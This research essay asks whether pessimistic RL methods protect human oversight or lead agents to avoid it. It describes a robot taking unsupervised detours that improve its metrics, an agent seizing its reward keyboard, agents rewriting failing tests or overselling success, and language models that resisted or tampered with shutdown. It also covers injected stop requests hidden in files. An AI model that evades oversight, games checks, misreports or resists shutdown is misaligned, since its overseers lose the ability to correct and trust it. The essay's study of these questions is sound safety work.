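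A robot that finds another way to finish the job would be harder to detect. To keep human help from inflating the results, the researchers record every episode completed with help as having the maximum length, and on real robots they count it as a failure. Suppose the delivery robot's crossing takes three steps, the detour takes six and the limit is ten, and the operator helps with half of the crossings. Under these rules, crossing has a success rate of 50% and an average length of 6.5 steps. If the robot switches to the detour, it succeeds every time in six steps, with no interventions and no violations. Every measure improves or stays the same, although the robot is no better at crossing and the operator no longer sees it try.

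The researchers also varied the threshold from 0.1, the most pessimistic setting, to 0.9. On a cube-lifting task, 0.1 slowed learning, and the success rate after 4,000 steps was 10% lower than at 0.7. Final success rates were similar for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7, which suggests that pessimism did no lasting harm. But the robot can't lift the cube without approaching it, so the task can't be used to test for state avoidance at any threshold.

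## How strong is the case that pessimism is a safety feature?

In most of the examples so far, a pessimistic agent that met something unfamiliar could try it or avoid it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can also hand control to a mentor, who may be a human. They proved that this agent, if it is pessimistic enough, is very unlikely to cause any kind of event that has never happened before. Disabling an overseer is usually such an event, so their result is a good reason to expect pessimism to protect oversight. Pessimism offers much less protection when the agent already knows how to bypass the overseer.

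### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards. It gives each model a probability, which it updates as it learns. Before acting, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It then scores each policy by its lowest value under any of the selected models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses the policy with the highest score, as in the robust planning described earlier. A higher β includes more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

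Suppose the delivery robot has three models of a junction that the city has just rebuilt.

| World-model | Probability | Value of crossing | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The junction works as before | 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Vehicles often block the junction | 16% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Crossing ends all future reward | 4% | 0 | 0.6 |

With β at 0.75, the robot considers only the first model and crosses. With β at 0.9, it also considers the second, so crossing has a worst case of 0.3 and the robot prefers the detour. With β at 0.97, it considers all three, and crossing has a worst case of 0.

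To decide whether to hand over control, the agent randomly draws one world-model, weighted by probability, and one model of how the mentor behaves. It then calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is 0. The agent therefore judges its own plans by the worst plausible model but the mentor's by a randomly drawn one. This difference makes it more inclined to defer, and an ordinary ensemble penalty has no equivalent.

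Suppose the mentor always crosses and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, which is one of Cohen and Hutter's suggestions. With β at 0.97 and the detour available, the robot's worst-case value is 0.6. It defers only if it draws the first model (80%) and a random amount below 0.2 (10%), which happens 8% of the time. If crossing were the only option, its worst-case value would be 0 and it would always defer. The detour makes the robot much less likely to defer, even though it is just as uncertain about the junction.

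If its beliefs stayed the same, a robot with an 8% chance of handing over on each visit would have about an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 20 visits. When it did, the mentor's crossing would give it evidence about the new junction. A pessimistic robot that can only cross or take the detour would never get that evidence.

### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is one of the agent's world-models and that the mentor's policy is one of its mentor-models. They then prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. So if the operator earns more by crossing the junction, the robot can't take the detour forever. But the result doesn't rule out avoiding the operator when doing so loses no reward.

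Their safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has not yet happened. Consider a world-model that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation can count against this model more than against the true one while $E$ has never happened. If β is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set, so any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another plan or defers. If $w_E$ is the prior probability of this model, the chance that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

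$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Designers don't have to describe $E$ in advance, which makes the theorem attractive for disasters nobody has thought of. $E$ only has to be simple enough for the agent's models to compute.

If $w_E$ is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires a very high β, at least 0.9999999. The paper's first author, michaelcohen (2020), writes in a forum post with the same title that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. In a comment on the post, the researcher Rohin Shah describes a big red button that the agent would very probably never press unless it had seen the mentor press it. Shah adds that an agent this cautious might end up always deferring.

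Nobody can build the agent in its general form, because it would have to update probabilities over an enormous set of models, possibly every computable one, and search all policies for the one with the best worst case. Cohen and Hutter say it is practical only with a very simple set of models. They also have no bound on how long the agent would take to match its mentor. Practical approximations would probably replace the exact reasoning with neural networks, and michaelcohen accepts that this could ruin the safety results. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to Conservative Q-learning (CQL) or any other method engineers use today.

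### Interference is unfamiliar too

The theorem suggests a reply to the worry about oversight. If pessimism deters the delivery robot from a junction it has crossed 36 times, it should deter the robot even more from cutting its video link, which it has never done. With the earlier penalty of 15/√n per step, a step in the junction loses 2.5, but an action that the log doesn't contain loses 15, more than the 10 that a delivery earns. CQL would push down the value of cutting the link, and implicit Q-learning would never estimate that value. This is an inference from how the methods work, and no experiment appears to have tested it.

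Cohen and Hutter give a related argument about an agent that seizes control of its own reward. Suppose a person enters an agent's rewards at a keyboard, and the agent considers two hypotheses. Its reward might depend on how satisfied the person is, or only on which keys are pressed. Ordinary work is worth 0.7 under both hypotheses, while seizing the keyboard is worth 1 if only the keys matter and 0.1 if satisfaction matters. An agent that gives the keys hypothesis 80% probability values seizing the keyboard at 0.82 on average, so it seizes it. An agent that plans for the worse hypothesis values seizing the keyboard at 0.1, so it keeps working. Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal and don't claim that it settles the matter.

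The reply has gaps even when the concern is interference. The theorem covers only events with no precedent, so it no longer applies to switching off the video link if an operator once did so for maintenance. Interference can also consist of ordinary movements. In the off-switch gridworld, the robot disables interruptions by stepping onto a button, so a log from an agent that explored at random could contain many such steps.

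An agent also has to represent a change before it can treat the change as unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, but in the tests it could be anywhere. The agent could ask an expert what to do whenever it was uncertain. Asking helped, but agents that measured uncertainty from their own action probabilities mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better, and about as well as using a detector for unusual observations.

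Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. A delivery robot's network might likewise fail to represent its video link. Pessimism would then not penalise a cut link, because the network would not distinguish it from a working one.

The reply also depends on real pessimism, not just a rule that keeps the agent close to human behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study reward-seeking agents that must stay close to the behaviour of a model trained to imitate trusted people. In a new situation, the model can't reliably predict what those people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. The agent can then choose those actions without departing far from the model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this rule may barely limit an idealised agent after a simple unprecedented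 event.

### A familiar detour breaks no precedent

Pessimism favours actions that are well represented in the robot's data. These include taking a quiet street, which the robot has done thousands of times, but not cutting a video link. If operators rarely watch that street closely, the robot can end up without useful supervision without doing anything new.

One of Cohen and Hutter's own examples shows that their agent can drift in this way. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. They prove that the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Both actions have precedents, so the agent can favour the one that has the higher reward.

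The same could happen with the delivery robot. Suppose its human drivers used a supervised and an unsupervised route equally often, and the supervised route yields less reward because a cautious operator often stops the robot. The robot can learn to prefer the unsupervised route while still earning at least as much reward as the drivers did.

In principle, a long run of detours could count as an unprecedented event, such as the first month without a crossing, and a sufficiently pessimistic version of the ideal agent would then hesitate to complete it. But designers would have to raise β for more complicated patterns. Most practical methods also evaluate single states and actions, so they would rate the hundredth detour in a row as just as familiar as the first.

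### Asking instead of going around

An agent that can ask for help has another way to respond to uncertainty. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) combined such requests with a penalty for getting stuck. They trained simulated robots in environments with irreversible states, such as when an object had fallen off the table and only a person could put it back. Their method, PAINT, gave every irreversible state a lower reward than any normal one. It also trained a classifier to recognise these states, so that the robot could ask for a reset when stuck.

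After each request, people labelled states in a binary search for the first irreversible one. This works because every later state before the reset is irreversible too. A recording of 10,000 steps takes about 14 labels. On object-handling tasks, PAINT needed around 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

PAINT's agents learned to avoid states that needed human help, which was the purpose of the penalty. Avoiding those states didn't conflict with the task because Xie and colleagues assumed that the best policy never enters an irreversible state. That assumption doesn't hold for a delivery robot with customers across the junction.

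Later work shows that the same measure of uncertainty can lead an agent to seek human help or to avoid it. An ensemble penalty lowers an option's value when the ensemble's members disagree, whereas EnsembleDAgger, a comparison method in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), asks a human to intervene. The paper's own robot can act, ask a quick question or request a physical intervention. It requests an intervention only when none of the actions it can generate would achieve the task, and it had the lowest human intervention rate of the methods tested. The rate was low partly because the researchers counted a question and its answer as a single step of intervention.

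### What makes asking worthwhile

Uncertainty alone is not a good reason for an agent to ask an expert, because asking gains nothing if the expert would be just as confused. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the best system defers to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking.

That rule covers a single decision, but an agent that moves around can also choose which decisions it will face. It will ask for help at the junction only if it values asking more than both crossing alone and taking the detour. An uncertain agent that knows help is available can therefore still take the detour.

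*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the system cannot go elsewhere. The system learns from past records which of two treatments suits each patient, and it can abstain by passing the patient to an expert or a safe default. It uses half of the data to find the policies that perform almost as well as the best one, then considers abstaining where those policies disagree. It values abstaining at the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus. If the treatments are worth 0.7 and 0.5, a bonus of 0.05 makes abstaining worth 0.65, so the system should treat the patient. If they are worth 0.62 and 0.58, abstaining is still worth 0.65 and is the better choice.

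The system's decisions don't affect which patients it sees, so it can't reduce its uncertainty by choosing easier ones. Pessimism or disagreement can then lead it to defer without giving it any reason to avoid particular states.

Cohen and colleagues propose a related remedy for agents that imitate people. Their pessimistic imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. It can use the leftover probability, which is zero if the models agree, to ask for help. If one model predicts a 70% chance of crossing and a 30% chance of taking the detour, and another predicts the reverse, the imitator crosses 30% of the time, takes the detour 30% of the time and asks for help 40% of the time.

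A second agent that maximises reward while staying close to this imitator can also stop and ask. But if the designers give an interrupted episode a value of zero, the agent has a reason to act on its own whenever it can. So the value they assign to asking matters as much as the pessimism. Researchers still lack a practical version of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might be a step towards one, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers the relevant possibilities.

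### A pessimistic method that learns to ask

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) come closest to putting these ideas into practice with an offline method. They used CQL to teach a tunnel-exploring robot when to alert its operator. At every step, the robot can either continue or ask for help. Its training data came from 134 simulated missions, plus further examples of interventions from a model of human operators.

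The reward makes useful requests very attractive. Exploring new ground earns 1, while a request that leads to a helpful intervention earns

$$1+10\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where Δ is the increase in explored area. For any positive increase, this is between 6 and 11. A request followed by an intervention that doesn't help costs 1, and so does an unanswered request when the robot would have made progress anyway. In simulation and in a study with human operators, the learned policy explored more efficiently and reduced unnecessary alerts. It also helped novices without making experts perform worse.

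This result shows that a pessimistic offline method can learn to approach its overseer when its data includes rewards for asking. Jiang and colleagues didn't vary the strength of CQL's penalty, so the result doesn't show that pessimism itself made the robot ask.

The earlier formula for CQL suggests that pessimism could discourage asking for help. Suppose that at the junction, asking is worth 8 to the delivery robot, continuing alone is worth 4, and α is 1. If a tenth of the logged decisions there were requests, always asking would score 8 − 9 = −1, while never asking would score about 3.9. The robot would prefer to ask only if requests made up at least about 19% of those decisions. CQL would also penalize pressing a new help button that nobody has used, as it would any other untested action.

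### Asking by rule

Designers can avoid this problem by using a fixed rule, rather than expected reward, to determine when the agent asks for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor when its current state is too far from any state where the mentor has recommended the action it is considering. Otherwise, it follows its prediction of what the mentor would do. The agent never observes rewards, so it has no reward-based reason to take a detour that the mentor wouldn't take.

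The reason given for including a mentor is a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Neither optimism nor pessimism solves it, because without help the agent has no information that distinguishes the two actions.

Plaut and colleagues prove that their agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, even when mistakes are permanent, and that the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. They compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place. In their view, earlier results such as Cohen and Hutter's instead start the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. By that standard, an agent already stuck in a permanently bad state counts as a success, because nobody could do better from there.

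The guarantee requires that what is safe in one state is usually safe in similar states, and that the agent can measure similarity. The agent may also have to make many requests. If $n$ numbers describe a state and the agent runs for $T$ steps, the bound on its requests grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, the bound allows about 32,000 requests in a million steps when $n$ is 1 and about 530,000 when $n$ is 10, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers.

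Experiments suggest that learning when to ask for help is still difficult. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. At every step, an agent had to decide whether to act or hand control to an expert it had not practised with. Across more than 2,600 trained policies, no method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy. *INSIGHT* (2025), which uses uncertainty in a robot model's outputs to trigger requests for help, found that detailed labels of when the robot needed help gave the most reliable results.

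Human attention is limited as well. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that needs a piece of information and can search for it or ask a person who isn't always available. If asking takes little effort, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. A delivery robot could similarly request help before it reaches the junction, so that waiting for an operator doesn't make the detour look better.

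### What removing pessimism would cost

Pessimism may cause state avoidance, but removing it would make offline agents overvalue untested actions again. Steier warns that policies that confidently choose such actions fail when deployed. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives a medical example, in which an overly optimistic system recommends treatments that look effective in limited data but are unproven or unsafe.

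The delivery robot could face the same problem. Suppose there are five shortcuts that nobody has logged, each truly worth 3 because the robot usually gets stuck and needs rescuing, and each with an independent 10% chance that the network's error raises its estimate above 8.1, the value of crossing the junction. There is then a 41% chance that at least one shortcut looks better than crossing. Without pessimism, the robot would take a shortcut in that case.

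This would bring the robot back into contact with its operator, but through repeated emergencies. People would intervene more often without having better control, and some failures might happen too quickly for anyone to stop.

Pessimism also works with less complete data. Its guarantees require good coverage only of the policy the learner is compared with. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that guarantees without pessimism require the log to cover every policy the learner might consider. A company whose log omits most of the dangerous things a robot could do therefore has a strong reason to keep pessimism and fix the avoidance another way, such as by collecting more supervised crossings.

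### When each side is right

The safety argument holds for harmful new actions that the agent recognises as new. It also holds when the log contains mostly supervised behaviour, or when the agent can't choose which situations it faces. Under those conditions, pessimism makes the agent less likely to disable its overseer or move out of the overseer's reach.

The worry that pessimism leads agents to avoid oversight is right when the logged data contains few examples of supervised states and the agent knows a good enough unsupervised alternative. Both arguments can apply to the same robot, which might never cut its video link and also never cross the junction.

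Whether the option of asking for help changes this depends on how the robot values a crossing with help. Suppose the delivery robot's log has 36 crossings, and the operator can drive it across on request. If the robot values a crossing with help at the full 8.1, it will ask as long as asking lowers the score by less than about 2.9, because the detour scores 5.2 after its penalty. If it applies the same penalty to a crossing with help as to one without, asking scores about 3.2, and the robot takes the detour even if the act of asking doesn't lower the score at all.

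## Does any of this apply to language-model agents?

Some of it might apply. Developers use several forms of pessimism when they train and run language models, and one widely used coding agent seldom stops to ask people for guidance. But no published experiment appears to test whether pessimism makes a language model less likely to involve its overseers. There is more evidence on whether models stop when told to, and it mostly supports explanations other than pessimism.

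### Where pessimism enters

Developers often fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model has flaws, the language model can learn to earn high scores without writing better responses. Researchers call this reward hacking.

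The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the language model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, training maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\big],\qquad\text{with the solution}\qquad \pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

RIFT's solution for robots had the same form. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

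Developers can also train several reward models and lower a response's score when they disagree, much as ensemble penalties do in control tasks. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The average isn't pessimistic, because one reward model that scores a response far too high can still raise the average. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that several teams combine the variance deduction with the reference penalty.

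Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression,

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where $p$ is a distribution over the rewards the response might deserve. A very large β gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score.

Suppose a coding agent is about to delete an old database table. Three reward models score pausing for approval at 2, 2 and −1, perhaps because one of them was trained on feedback from people who disliked interruptions. All three score going ahead at 0.8. The average score for pausing is 1, which is higher than 0.8, so the agent should pause if it uses the average. The lowest score for pausing is −1, and the formula with β at 1 gives about 0. Both are below 0.8, so under either rule the agent should go ahead.

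### From curiosity to caution

Designers can also apply pessimism after training, when a system chooses among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one a reward model scores highest. Accuracy often rises with N at first and then falls, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an odd answer that the reward model scores too highly.

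Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, address this by flipping the sign of an exploration bonus, as count-based pessimism does. The bonus, known as curiosity, is a network's prediction error, and the researchers' method, called caution, subtracts it instead:

1. Freeze the reward model and take its internal activations at an early layer (the tenth, in the main tests) as the target.
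2. Let the language model answer up to 5,000 training questions, and train a second network to predict the target activations for those answers. This needs no human labels.
3. For each new candidate answer, measure the squared error of that prediction, $\alpha(x,y)$. The error should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.
4. Return the answer with the highest value of $\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the pessimism.

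Yu and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on two harder problem sets. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
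| Caution alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced reward hacking on GSM8K. On the harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer.

Accuracy depended on the choice of target. When the researchers used a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Rezaeifar and colleagues had similar trouble with the same signal in robot tasks. A more accurate predictor didn't help either, apparently because it also predicted unusual answers well.

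In one example, a long, wrong answer that the reward model had ranked near the top dropped to 996th of 1,000 when the caution penalty was applied. Yu and colleagues think it dropped because it lacked the required final line with the answer. A question back to the user would also lack that line, so it might be penalized too. They expect caution to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested only reasoning problems, where asking a person was never the right response.

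*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training, which keeps a reasoning model close to familiar behaviour, can amplify reward hacking when the model later learns online.

### When a penalty suppresses asking and when it protects it

For a coding agent, the responses that matter most to oversight include pausing for approval, reporting an error and handing a task back. Whether pessimism suppresses them depends on how often the reference model produces them and whether the reward model scores them highly.

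The solution to the training objective shows this for the agent with the database table. Suppose the agent either pauses for approval or goes ahead, and the reward model scores one option a point higher than the other.

| Reference model pauses | Reward model favours | After training, β = 0.25 | After training, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the time | Pausing | 63% | 8% |
| 30% of the time | Pausing | 96% | 54% |
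| 3% of the time | Going ahead | 0.06% | 1% |
| 30% of the time | Going ahead | 0.8% | 14% |

A strong penalty keeps the agent close to its earlier behavior. This slows both the spread of a rare good habit and the loss of a good habit that the reward model undervalues. The penalty doesn't make rare responses rarer by itself, because the agent would keep pausing as often as before if both responses scored the same.

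Pessimism lowers the scores of requests for approval by subtracting λ times each answer's unfamiliarity. Suppose a request for approval scores 1.5 with an unfamiliarity of 2, an answer that goes ahead scores 1 with an unfamiliarity of 0, and λ is 0.5. The request's score falls to 0.5 while the other stays at 1, so the system returns the answer that goes ahead. Drawing more candidates wouldn't help. If 3% of candidates are requests for approval, a pool of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but the system would still reject it.

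The same deduction can favor honest reporting. If a test fails, one candidate might rewrite the test so that it passes, with a score of 2 and an unfamiliarity of 3. Another might report the failure, with a score of 1 and an unfamiliarity of 0. With λ at 0.5, the first candidate's score falls to 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and the second's stays at 1, so the agent reports the failure.

These derivations cover only single responses. An agent that works for hours could also learn to choose subtasks that never require approval, which would be closer to the robot's detour. The methods above don't show whether that happens.

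### How often do agents ask?

The best public figures come from usage logs. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back on its work after nearly half of their prompts.

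Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked questions more often in its own, larger sample. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval before acting. If that 11% also held for the SWE-chat sessions, Claude Code would stop for approval in roughly one turn in 300, and 5,000 turns would give a predictor about 16 training examples.

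Whether sixteen examples are enough may depend on how closely requests for approval resemble other questions. The logs also record the behavior of a finished product, whereas the penalties depend on the reference model or on the answers used to train the predictor. No developer appears to have published how often its reference model asks for approval, although a developer could measure this by sampling from the model.

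Some training data probably contains few cases in which an agent asks a person a question and gets a useful reply. Baumann and colleagues compare SWE-chat with ten other datasets of agent behaviour, and none of the ten includes prompts from real users. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) teaches models to ask, but when a question and a direct answer do equally well, its labels favour the direct answer to prevent needless questions. Other training raises the rate of asking. For example, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

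Bad responses can be rare too. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A penalty on unfamiliar responses could therefore reduce both false reports of success and requests for approval.

### What shutdown tests have measured

A model that keeps working after an order to stop might seem to confirm the worry. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes one prominent test, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

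OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, researchers told three models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to run the command, and the models stopped resisting.

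These results are consistent with a conflict between instructions, since the models had a task to finish and at first no clear order to abandon it. They don't rule out an influence from training, because a clear instruction also makes compliance a more familiar response. But pessimism doesn't explain this resistance well. Some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism, which is presumably much rarer in training data than running the next command, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions should have discouraged it.

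*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in more varied settings. It inserted a shutdown request partway through recorded sessions from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 50 sessions per source, for 63,000 tests in all. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

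Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In an earlier set of runs, the researchers sent the requests as plain text, with no trusted operator or signature check. They also hid 32 unauthorised stop requests per model in files and query results, where the right response was to carry on. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped by hidden requests |
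|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the non-compliance without the check may reflect reasonable doubt about who sent the message. Fable 5 ignored almost every hidden request and 23% of the genuine requests it couldn't verify. Even with the check available, 38.6% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench called the request suspicious.

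Doubt about whether the order was genuine doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses, the model prioritized the task, and in another 8% it described the work as nearly finished. Some of the rest look harmless. In 18.5% of cases, the model accepted the order but chose "postpone", which counted as non-compliance.

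Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish motives. Their tests also begin when the request arrives, so they would miss an agent that kept its operator from sending one. The seven models differ widely, and in far more than the strength of any pessimistic penalty, so comparing them can't isolate the penalty's effect. Neither study varied how its models were trained.

### Why the source of resistance matters

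Thorstad argues that evidence of resistance in some situations isn't enough to show that future systems would resist when the stakes are catastrophic. That conclusion also requires assumptions about what the systems value and how they respond to requests. An AI that would rather finish its task may still stop when asked, just as a dog that would rather eat something it found on a walk may drop it when told to.

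Thorstad accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests, which is close to the worry about thin coverage, and that adding more could improve safety. But Thorstad also expects models to generalise from similar cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake will probably not steal another. If so, the proper response to a shutdown request could be familiar to a model even if such requests were rare in its training data.

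Researchers could find out whether pessimism contributes by adapting the test proposed for robots. They would give copies of one model the same instructions, but vary the penalty strength and the number of approval requests in the reference data. They would then measure how often each copy asked for approval when it should.

A wrong diagnosis can lead developers to choose a fix that makes agents less useful. Thorstad's example is training agents to be indifferent to how long they run, which also makes them pass up useful work that takes longer. If the cause is an unclear order, developers can reword it, and if the agent doubts who sent the order, they can add a signature check. Removing pessimism would address neither problem, and in the GSM8K tests it would have cut accuracy at N = 512 from 81.1% to 71.5%.
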